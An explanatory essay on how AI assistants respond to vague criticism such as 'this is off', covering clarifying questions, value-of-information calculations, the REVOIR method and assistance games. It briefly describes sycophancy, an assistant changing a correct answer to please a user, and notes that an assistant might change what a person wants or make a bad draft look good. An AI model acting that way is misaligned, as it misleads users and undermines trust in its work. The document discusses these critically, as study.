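# Should an AI Assistant Ask Clarifying Questions About the Feedback It Receives?

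## What unclear criticism is and how an assistant can respond

When an AI assistant drafts a letter or fixes a piece of code, the person may respond with criticism, meaning negative feedback on the result. Criticism can be a correction, which names the change the person wants, or a bare complaint, in which the person makes clear that something is wrong but not what it is or how to fix it. An assistant that receives a bare complaint can act on a guess about what the person wants or ask a clarifying question. Both approaches have drawbacks. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unclear first requests and found that those that mostly assumed got the user's meaning wrong more often, while a model instructed to ask prolonged the conversation with repeated and irrelevant questions.

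For example, a user asks an assistant to draft an email telling a client that a report will arrive a week late. The assistant writes four sentences: a cheerful greeting, an apology, the new delivery date (Friday the 14th) and an offer of a phone call. The user replies, "this is off".

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted the feedback in logs of real chats. They separated users who point out an error and give some information about it from users who only point it out ("That's incorrect"). Users in the second group accounted for 13 of the 101 cases of feedback they found by hand.

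### What "this is off" leaves open

Criticism can be unclear about where the fault is. In a complaint about an email, "this" might mean the greeting, the date or the whole email. *ReIn* (2026), a paper on how conversational systems recover from errors, lists a "this" or "that" with no clear referent as one type of ambiguous request, which leads the system to act on the wrong thing.

An assistant may know which part of its answer the user dislikes and still not know how to fix it. If the user had written "the apology is off", the assistant still could not tell whether to shorten the apology, make it warmer or cut it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this distinction in an experiment. A model deliberately damaged good answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition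 and so deletes every account. The model then wrote simulated feedback on each damaged answer at three levels: that the answer is wrong, what the problem is, and how to fix it. "This is off" is at the first level, and "the apology is off" falls between the first and second.

It can also be unclear how widely a complaint applies. A user who finds the greeting too cheerful may want a more sober one in this email, because the news is bad, in every email to this client, or in all future emails. Models handle this poorly even when the user states the limits, which a bare complaint doesn't do. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) examined feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that simply adding it to a model's instructions led the model to apply it where it wasn't relevant.

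Feedback also differs in how many people it should apply to. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction applies to one diner, and a developer who trained the assistant on it could end up with one that gives everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify whether pieces of real negative feedback contained something that should apply to all future users with the same question. The model classified 47.9% as doing so, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 classifications. The rest includes both personal preferences and feedback with nothing to act on.

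Finally, the complaint may be mistaken. The user may believe, for example, that the 14th is a Thursday when it isn't. An assistant that changes a correct date because the user seems displeased is being sycophantic, which means it gives in to please the user whether or not the user is right. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about their use of chat assistants. One complained that the AI sometimes agrees when the user is wrong and a person would object.

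How much an assistant should defer to a complaint depends on what the complaint is about. The user is close to the final authority on the tone of their own email, but if they dispute what day the 14th falls on, the assistant should check a calendar. An assistant that doesn't know which sentence the user dislikes therefore doesn't know whether it should simply give way.

### The possible responses

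| Response | With the email | What it demands of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and revise | A new draft with a shorter apology and no comment | Find what changed and judge whether it was the right thing |
| Revise and state the assumption | The same draft, plus "I took the apology to be the problem and shortened it" | Check one sentence, and object if the guess was wrong |
| Offer two versions | One formal draft, one warm draft | Read both, then pick one or reject both |
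| Ask a closed question | "Is it the tone or the date?" | Choose, or explain that it is neither |
| Ask an open question | "What feels off about it?" | Diagnose the fault and put it into words |
| Keep the answer and explain it | "Your first message gave the 14th, so I have kept it" | Follow the reasoning, then accept it or argue |

Models mostly guess when a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time and rarely asked anything. Those were first questions, so the figure only hints at how models respond to criticism. A guess requires no extra work from the user at first, and if it is right the matter is closed. If it is wrong, the user has to read another draft and write a second complaint, and a bigger rewrite means more to check. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how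 Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". It gives the example of a user who wants an essay to flow better and probably does not want its content rewritten. The same restraint seems right for the email, since someone who dislikes the greeting has not asked for four new sentences.

Stating an assumption takes little effort and seems better than guessing silently, though not everyone considers it an improvement. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding models on ambiguous instructions, treats "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure because the model has invented a constraint when it should have asked. That may be fair for code, where a false assumption can remain in a program for months. But when the assistant is revising an unsent email, the user can read the stated assumption and correct any misunderstanding in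 one short message.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, developed a way to offer versions in response to first requests. They trained a model to list the possible readings of a request, each with its own answer. Asked for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return one database query in which the budget limits both genres and one in which it limits only the thrillers. The user can then pick one without answering a question first. They expect at most five readings and suggest that a question may work better when there are more. *AQuA* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions about images, similarly recommends inferring the answer where context allows, listing the answers where there are few, and asking otherwise.

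Offering two versions works less well when a complaint gives no details. If a text has four sentences and each has, say, three possible fixes, there are already twelve ways to read the complaint, before considering how widely it is meant to apply. Two versions help only when the assistant has good reason to think the problem is something that differs between them.

A closed question is easier to answer than an open one but more likely to mislead, because it supplies a list of possible answers. A user who objected to the offer of a phone call may settle for "tone" because it was on the list. This is a mild case of steering, which means shaping what people want, say or accept through how a question is put. An open question leaves the user free but asks for the detail they left out, and perhaps they could not supply it. Several of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said that they recognise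 a bad answer but struggle to explain why it is bad. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), which concerns factual questions, lists the user's ability to answer as one condition of a good clarifying question. *ClarEval* marks down "Can you provide more details?" because it gives the user no clue which details are missing, and "What feels off about it?" has nearly the same fault. Still, an assistant with no idea what is wrong gains little from a closed question, which would only be a guess.

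Keeping the answer makes sense mainly when the complaint may be mistaken. If the user was objecting to the greeting, defending the date wastes their time. The assistant can also explain its view and still do what the user asks. When a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concern and then fix the bug the user's way.

An assistant can combine these, for instance by toning down the greeting and asking about the date in the same message. Developers' published guidance leaves assistants much discretion. Under Anthropic's document, Claude should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", which leaves open what counts as genuine. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, also covers underspecified instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as partly a target and doesn't claim that the company's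 models already follow it perfectly. A workable rule has to weigh how much an answer would improve the next draft against the effort of answering.

### The models behind the assistant

The assistant in the example is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. This does not by itself make it helpful, since a likely continuation of a complaint is another complaint. Developers therefore add a second phase of training, using examples and people's preferences.

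The raw material is simple. In the method that Anthropic describes, crowdworkers look at two outputs from a model and choose one. Each choice gives a preference pair, that is, one request with a preferred reply and a rejected reply. From many such pairs developers build a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a single score. Stephan and colleagues set out the usual formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

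probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards. The model writes replies, and training makes those with high rewards more likely, usually while keeping the model fairly close to where it started. A model can also make the comparisons, as in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where the human contribution is a written list of principles. Saparina and Lapata calculated the reward with a formula instead of using comparisons. For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model lists, so finding two out of three gets two thirds. For a clear request, it is the share of listed answers that are right, so listing one right answer and two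 wrong ones gets one third. This second rule discourages the model from treating clear requests as ambiguous.

Training can reinforce only what the reward measures. When a person compares a finished email with a clarifying question, only the email completes the task right away. To prefer the question, they would have to imagine the rest of the conversation.

To train or test a model on whole conversations, researchers need someone to answer its questions. People are slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use a user simulator, a language model that plays the person and is usually given a hidden intent. Dutta and colleagues give theirs a short list of preferences. For a request about senior employees, the list might specify that "senior" refers to age, and above what age. If the model's answer breaks a preference, the simulator replies with that preference. If the model asks about something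 on the list, the simulator supplies it, and if the model asks about anything else, the simulator tells it to use its best judgment. Dutta and colleagues aim to control what information the model receives and when, rather than to imitate real users faithfully.

Because of that control, whenever this simulator criticises a wrong answer, it also gives an accurate correction. The simulator in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is similar. It is instructed that it knows exactly what it meant, and it responds to an off-target answer with one sentence pointing towards the intended meaning. Neither simulator would ever give vague criticism such as "this is off". Results from such set-ups are therefore about unclear first requests followed by well-informed corrections, and they probably overstate how well a model would handle people who are vaguer.

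### How criticism differs from an unclear first request

Most research on clarifying questions starts with the user's first request. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, divide the problem into deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and using the answer. They note that many ambiguous sentences have one dominant reading ("She's from Boston" seldom means Boston, Georgia), and that a system should then proceed without asking. They also separate uncertainty about what the user meant from lack of knowledge, because a question can resolve only the first. These points apply reasonably well to criticism. For example, an assistant may understand that an apology sounds insincere and still be unable to write a better one.

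Feedback differs from a request because it is, as Sharma and colleagues put it, retrospective, so there is already a draft to point at. They built a chat interface in which users highlight a passage and attach a comment. A user who highlights the greeting shows where the fault is without having to describe it. The assistant can also point to a passage by quoting the sentence it suspects is at fault.

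The user has also already put effort into writing a request and reading a disappointing draft. In the same interviews, one person described giving up on feedback once the AI gets basic things wrong more than twice, and another gives up on a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it isn't working. A clarifying question may use up some of the user's patience, but so does a second wrong guess, and some interviewees complained that their tools never ask. Because the interviews rely on sixteen people recalling their habits, they can show that these reactions exist but hardly how common they are.

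A clarifying question can sound defensive when it follows criticism. "What do you mean?" is harmless after a request, but a user who has just said "this is off" may hear it as a challenge to justify the complaint. This is a conjecture about tone, and the interviews support it only indirectly. People missed the facial expressions that would show them whether a listener had understood, and a typed question has no expression to soften it. Wording probably matters a good deal. By asking "Is the apology too much?", the assistant acknowledges that something may be wrong with the draft, whereas "What's wrong with it?" leaves the user to prove it.

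## When asking is worth its cost

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) show how anyone who can delay a decision to learn more can weigh the benefit of an answer against the cost of getting it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on assistants that carry out long tasks, treats the choice between asking and carrying on as a special case of this problem.

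### The value of an answer

In the earlier example of the email about the late report, the user has written "this is off", and the assistant suspects the cheerful greeting (probability 0.5), the apology (0.3) or the offer of a phone call (0.2). We assume for now that exactly one of these is the problem and that each has one obvious fix. A draft is worth 1 to the user if it has the right fix and 0 otherwise. The effort of reading and answering a question reduces that value by 0.1. These numbers are invented, and a real assistant would have to infer the probabilities from what the user has said and done, which is itself a hard problem.

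If the next draft is final, the assistant's best option without asking is to change the greeting, which has an expected value of 0.5. If it first asks what is wrong and the user names the fault, the draft will be right whichever fault it was. Subtracting 0.1 for asking gives an expected value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. The value of information is how much better the assistant can expect its next action to be with the answer than without it, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The question would be worth asking as long as the amount subtracted for asking was below 0.5.

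Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the same calculation out for language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the assistant gives to each possible intent θ, and let U(θ, a) be how good action a is if θ is what the user wants. The best the assistant can do without asking is then

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a).

A question q has several possible answers y. Each has a probability p(y) and would change the assistant's beliefs from b to some new set b(y), after which the assistant could again pick its best action. So

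value of information of q = Σ p(y) · V(b(y)) − V(b).

The assistant looks for the question with the largest value of information and asks it if that value exceeds the cost. Otherwise it acts.

The value of an answer can't fall below zero, because the assistant could always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes, states the underlying theorem that if evidence is free and might change a decision, it is strictly better to wait for it. This holds only if the question changes nothing except what the assistant knows. If a closed question nudges the user into saying "tone", or a question irritates them, the assistant could end up worse off for having asked.

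The calculation also accounts for the stakes, which a simple confidence rule, such as asking whenever the assistant is less than 90% sure, doesn't. Dong and colleagues had models play a version of Twenty Questions in which they either guessed an animal from a set of 100, for a reward of 1, or diagnosed a patient from a set of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. Each question reduced the reward by 0.05 in both tasks. When diagnosing the patient, the model that calculated the value of information kept asking for several rounds after a method based on a confidence threshold had stopped.

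### After a wrong guess

The next draft usually isn't final, so if the assistant changes the greeting when the user was unhappy with the apology, the user can say so. Suppose that having to reject a wrong draft and explain the real fault reduces the value of the result by 0.15, which is more than answering a question does, because the user also has to read the draft. If the assistant guesses right half the time, the result is worth 1 in those cases and 0.85 in the rest, for an average of 0.925. Asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should guess. Guessing does better because the user has to make a correction only when the guess is wrong, but would have to answer a question every time.

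Guessing's advantage is small and depends on the user staying. If 30% of users give up after a wrong guess and get nothing, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.7975, and asking is again the better choice. Asking becomes better once about 6% of users leave after a wrong guess. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed described giving up on an assistant, though not after a single bad draft.

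Some mistakes cause much more trouble than a second message. An assistant with access to the user's mailbox might send the client a version with the wrong fix, and somebody would then have to write again to explain. Suppose undoing all of this counts as a loss of 3. Guessing is then worth 1 half of the time and 1 − 3 = −2 the other half, an average of −0.5. That is worse than leaving the bad draft alone, which is worth 0.

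One rule covers all four cases. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess compared with a right one, and c the cost of a question. Asking is better when

c < (1 − p) × L.

The right-hand side is the assistant's expected loss if it guesses. Equivalently, the assistant should guess when its confidence is above 1 − c/L.

| After a wrong guess | Loss (L) | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Guess if more confident than |
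|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong draft is final | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90% |
| The user corrects it | 0.15 | 0.925 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 30% of users leave and the rest correct it | 0.405 | 0.7975 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Someone has to undo the action | 3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 97% |

The values in the last column vary a lot, even though the complaint and the email are the same each time. An assistant that only drafts text for a patient user can guess on weak evidence, but one that sends the email should be nearly certain of its guess. If a wrong guess causes no more trouble than a question, the assistant should never ask.

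*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies the same reasoning to LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or go ahead. Horvitz calculated how the expected value of each option changes with the probability that the user wanted one, and found two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the program should do nothing, between the two it should ask, and above the higher one it should act. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted appointment window is a worse nuisance to someone deep in other work, so the probability must be higher before the program acts.

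Horvitz also recommended making wrong guesses less harmful. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week, so the user was at least near the right place. Similarly, an assistant revising the email could change only the greeting and mark the change, so the user could see it at a glance and undo it easily. This lowers L, so the assistant has less need to ask.

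### When the user cannot say what is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that every user can answer the question fully, but some can't. Suppose that a share s of users can name the fault when asked, and that the rest reply "no idea, it just is", which tells the assistant nothing new. The benefit of asking is then multiplied by s, and the rule becomes c < s × (1 − p) × L. If the next draft is final, asking is still worthwhile as long as at least one user in five can answer. If users can respond to a wrong draft but 30% would leave instead, about half of all users need to be able to answer.

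Users who can't diagnose a fault may still recognise it when the assistant names it. "Is it the greeting?" is easy to answer, but the answer gives less information than an answer to an open question would. A "yes" leads to the right fix, while a "no" leaves the apology at 0.6 and the phone call at 0.4, so the assistant would try the apology. If the next draft is final, the overall probability that it is right, whichever answer the user gives, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 for asking the question gives a value of 0.7. An open question does better only if more than 60% of users can answer it. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely the user is to be able to name the fault, and a bare complaint is some evidence that they can't.

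Corrections are not reliable either. The argument for guessing assumed that the user would explain what was wrong with the new draft. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people do something similar. Nineteen people played the operator of a business, such as a transport firm, and an AI model drew up plans for them. The operators had notes of facts missing from the model's records, for instance that one vehicle had to be back by ten. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. When a language model played the operator, only 7% of its replies left out the fact.

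This is evidence about criticism itself, which is rare in this field, but it isn't a perfect match for the email. Tang and colleagues told participants to answer only questions about particular objects, which may have made them less forthcoming in general. On the other hand, the participants had the missing facts in front of them, and a user with a vague sense that an email is wrong does not.

In the worked example, vague corrections reduce the value of guessing only slightly, because even "still off" rules out one reading. If users never explain, the assistant can try the greeting, then the apology, then the phone call. Guessing is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.895, just under the 0.9 for asking. If 43% of corrections are vague, guessing is worth about 0.912, slightly more than asking. But elimination works here only because there are three candidates with one fix each.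 With twelve equally likely readings, the assistant would produce five or six wrong drafts on average before the right one, and the value of guessing would drop to 0.175, even if the user tolerated every wrong draft.

### Information that changes nothing

Many methods choose questions by a different measure, information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty. It goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The unit is the bit, the amount someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If the assistant expects a "yes" with probability p, and the user answers accurately, a yes-or-no question has an information gain of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The gain is largest when both answers are equally likely. It does not depend on what the assistant will do with the answer.

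To see how this can go wrong, suppose the assistant now has different suspicions about the email. The greeting may be too cheerful for bad news (0.4), the greeting may be too familiar for this client (0.4), or the user may not want to offer a phone call (0.2). Replacing the greeting with "Dear Ms Okafor" would fix either problem with it. If the assistant didn't ask, it would make that change and be right with probability 0.8.

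"Is the greeting too cheerful?" has an information gain of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, but its value of information is zero because the assistant replaces the greeting whatever the answer. A "no" makes the phone call a little more likely, but only one in three, so the greeting is still the better bet. The user's effort in answering also counts as 0.1 against the question. "Is it the phone call?" has an information gain of only 0.72 bits, but the assistant will act differently depending on the answer and be right either way, which raises its chance of success from 0.8 to 1. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain would therefore ask the first one, even though only the second improves its chance of success.

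Tang and colleagues built this distinction into their test of 43 planning tasks by pairing facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. In a task about shared rides, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline doesn't. In another, about blending sweets, finding out the true price of glucose syrup can't improve the decision, because the best recipe stays the same. A person might well think the price important, since it cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800.

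The models were only slightly more likely to learn useful facts than irrelevant ones. Before submitting a first plan, three of the four models learned between 39% and 52% of the facts that mattered and between 32% and 41% of the matching facts that didn't. The fourth hardly asked anything. On the larger tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked 11 questions per task there and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of those that didn't. All these questions came before the operator had criticised anything, so the test can't show whether models choose better questions after a complaint, though there seems little reason to expect that they would.

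### REVOIR, a method that calculates the value of asking

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh, Lee and Zhi-Xuan describe an assistant that makes this calculation during a conversation. They call it REVOIR. It starts from the idea of an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one goal that only the person knows, and it needs no extra training, since an ordinary language model supplies all the estimates. In their test on ambiguous questions, each turn goes like this:

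1. **Beliefs.** The model writes down five possible readings of what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For the email, one reading might be "the user finds the greeting too cheerful for bad news".
2. **The value of acting.** The model drafts an answer and judges how well it would satisfy a user who had each reading in mind. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading the draft, is the value of acting if the answer is final. If the user can correct it, the model also imagines the correction that each kind of user would write, updates its beliefs and estimates how good a second attempt would be. REVOIR adds that value, less the cost of the correction, in proportion to the chance of a correction, which it takes to be 1 minus the largest weight.
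3. **The value of asking.** The model writes five candidate questions. For each one it imagines the answer that a user with each reading would give, updates its beliefs, and works out the value of acting at that point. REVOIR averages these values and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply.
4. **The decision.** If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it and begins again with the user's reply. Otherwise it gives its draft.

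The second step is unusual because earlier methods generally assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant answers, as in the top row of the table above. REVOIR can also handle the second row, where the assistant can learn what the user wants from a correction instead of by asking.

#### Ambiguous questions, with and without corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, and kept 200 of them for the final test. An example is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. They gave the intended meaning to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that simulated the user and also graded the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. In one version of the test, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, while in the other the simulated user could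 accept the answer or correct it, up to five times.

They compared REVOIR with a version of itself that went by information gain, with an assistant that asked until its beliefs were concentrated enough, and with ReAct, a common set-up in which the model reasons briefly and then decides for itself whether to ask. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they used, at the tightest limits on message length:

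| Method | Questions (answer final) | Correctness | Questions + corrections (user can correct) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR with information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Ask until sure enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

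Correctness differed little between the methods, with ReAct slightly ahead. There wasn't much room for improvement, since a model given the reference answer to rephrase scored only 0.619. REVOIR's advantage with this model was needing fewer questions. When the user could correct mistakes, it asked about half as many as before, while the other question-asking methods in the table all asked more. Its total of questions and corrections rose slightly at these limits, from 1.94 to 2.24. With the loosest limits, the total fell from 5.57 questions to 3.85 questions and corrections (2.58 and 1.27). With the larger models Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave more correct answers than ReAct, which asked hardly any questions.

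The researchers also varied GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort in the ReAct set-up, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it replies. The model asked very few questions at any setting above "low", and its answers did not improve steadily with more effort. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers' explanation is that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether they had understood the question. That is plausible, but the researchers varied reasoning effort only in small, cheap models, and larger ones may behave differently.

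However, when another small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered at once with some reasoning, it beat every method that asked questions. It covered several readings in one long answer, for example by naming the actors in four versions of the Santa story, and the grading did not penalize length. A list of four actors may be a perfectly good reply, and it is certainly less trouble than a question, but four rewritten emails would be more of a burden.

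#### How far the simulated users resemble people

The simulated users were cooperative, so the researchers also had the simulator brush off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", without telling REVOIR to expect this. When the answer was final, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers with both Llama models. When the user could make corrections, it came within 0.004 of the information-gain version on the smaller model while asking about half as many questions. So the method still seems to work when users won't answer some of its questions.

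It is less clear that it would tolerate users who don't make corrections. People recruited at a university read 89 of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. In six cases the simulator was stricter because the answer looked fine but conflicted with the meaning the user was supposed to have in mind.

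Unnoticed errors are a worse problem for guessing than vague corrections. If a user doesn't notice that the answer is wrong, they won't correct it, and the guess becomes final. The risk is probably smaller after criticism, because the user is already looking for faults, and smaller still when the criticism is about the tone of their own email. It could be serious if the assistant has changed a figure in a long report and the user only skims the new version.

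The test still begins with unclear first requests, and its simulator never makes a bare complaint such as "this is off". The method allows REVOIR to start from a complaint, since it can interpret one like any other message, but nobody has yet shown how well that would work.

#### Household preferences

The second test, ADAPT, has an assistant prepare breakfast in a text-based simulation of a home with over 230 objects. The user asks for a dish, such as an omelet, and has preferences the assistant doesn't know, like non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the percentage of preferences that the result satisfies. Users answer questions but never volunteer corrections, so the assistant's guess is again final.

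Using Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among its examples and 56% for new users, with about two questions per task. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions in this test satisfied 44% and 43%, with nearly ten questions. An assistant that always asked used roughly 22 questions but satisfied only 52% and 51%. One that was given all the preferences from the start satisfied 65.5%.

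The decision rule can't fully explain why two questions beat 22. REVOIR also keeps a separate probability for each preference. When it weighed complete sets of preferences instead, with no example profiles, it satisfied only about 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. With separate probabilities and still no examples, it reached about 50%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from how the assistant represents the user's wishes, not from knowing when to ask. This suggests that an assistant told "this is off" should keep separate estimates for the greeting, the apology and the phone call, rather than relying on one complete theory of what the user dislikes.

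### Setting the cost and looking further ahead

So far, researchers have chosen by hand how much to penalize an assistant for asking a question. On the ambiguous questions, REVOIR based the penalty on message length. In the main tests, there was no penalty up to 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the penalty then rose to 1 at twice that length. A short, needless question therefore carried no penalty, although it could annoy the user as much as a long one. On ADAPT, the penalty for a question was 0.0005, which is almost nothing. Dong and colleagues penalize every question equally, however many the assistant has already asked. A penalty may not even be warranted, since participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) were more satisfied with an assistant that asked than with one that didn't.

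The size of the penalty for asking greatly affects the results. When Dong and colleagues ran their combined animal and medical game with Gemini 2.5 Flash and deducted 0.05 per question, their method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best hand-tuned alternative. When they deducted 0.20, it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked would have scored 0. An accurate calculation could not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. They also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Overestimating the value of questions does little harm when asking has almost no downside, but it matters much more when the user is already unhappy with the work.

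REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. It estimates the value of asking one question and then acting, with at most one correction after that, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. In Tang and colleagues' task about shared rides, for example, a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes doesn't change the best plan if the assistant has only its records, but it does once the assistant also has the day's other facts. An assistant that values each question separately would have no reason to ask about the rule at the outset. The same could happen with the email. Whether the client prefers formal letters may not affect the choice of fix until the assistant has learned that the apology is the problem and has to decide whether to make it warmer or stiffer.

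## Learning what a person wants from their criticism

The calculations above assumed a probability for each thing that might be wrong with the email. In practice, the assistant has to estimate these probabilities from what the person says and does, including their complaints. Most research on this problem comes from robotics and simulated games, where people criticize an assistant through actions rather than words, such as pushing its arm or breaking a block it has placed.

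### The assistance game

The usual definition of the assistance game comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A person and a robot act in a shared world over a series of steps. The definition specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probabilities that those actions lead to each new state, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ representing what the person wants. Both players know the initial probability of each θ, but only the person knows the true one. Both receive the same reward at every step and try to maximize the total. In a chat, the state would be the conversation so far, the person's actions would include complaints and corrections, and the assistant's would include drafts and questions.

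The assistant in this game asks questions because its reward depends on θ, and an answer may reveal which action serves θ better. It heeds corrections for the same reason, since a person who knows θ and shares the reward is unlikely to correct an action that serves θ. An assistant that was certain of θ would have no reason to ask and would have to treat any correction as the person's mistake. The game gives no reward for asking questions, obeying or winning the person's approval, so the assistant gains nothing by making a bad draft look good.

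The person also has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started out considering every preference equally likely can then infer only that she prefers paperclips, not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but a robot that takes this to mean she values them almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, a user who takes ten seconds to explain a complaint may avoid getting a bad draft.

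Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant relies only on the current state and its probabilities for θ, so it doesn't need to remember everything that has happened. Finding that pair can still be very hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game that in the long run achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. But these algorithms direct both players, and real users don't follow an algorithm when they complain.

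The definition assumes that the person knows θ from the start. In practice, some users may find out what they want only when they see a draft. The game also holds θ fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that an assistant could make its job easier by changing what the person wants.

### What the assistant can learn from a bare complaint

Suppose an assistant has written a speech for a colleague's leaving party. Before getting feedback, it thinks the draft is fine (probability 0.6), too formal (0.2), too long (0.12) or wrong about a fact, such as the year the colleague joined (0.08). For simplicity, the draft has at most one fault. The user complains 80% of the time if the draft has a fault and 5% of the time if it is fine, perhaps after misreading it. These numbers are again invented.

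After the user writes "this is off", Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a complaint in that case, then divides by the sum of the products (here 0.35) so that the results add up to 1.

| The draft is | Before | Chance of a complaint | Product | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Too formal | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.46 |
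| Too long | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.27 |
| Wrong about a fact | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.18 |

The probability that something is wrong rises from 40% to 91%, but the probabilities of the three faults are still in the ratio 5:3:2, because the update multiplied each by the same 0.8. The complaint is therefore strong evidence that the draft needs to change, but it doesn't help identify which fault to fix. The email calculations in effect started from this point, since they assumed that the draft had one of three faults, in the same proportions, and that there was no chance it was fine.

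In this example, about one complaint in twelve concerns a draft with nothing wrong. That share depends on the user. If someone complains about 30% of good drafts, 36% of their complaints concern a good draft, and an assistant that rewrites after every complaint will often make the draft worse.

The ratio does change if people complain more readily about some faults than others. Suppose users complain about 90% of factual errors but only 30% of speeches that are too formal or too long. The products are then 0.06 for formality, 0.036 for length and 0.072 for a factual error, a ratio of 5:3:6. A factual error is now the most likely explanation, although it was initially the least likely fault.

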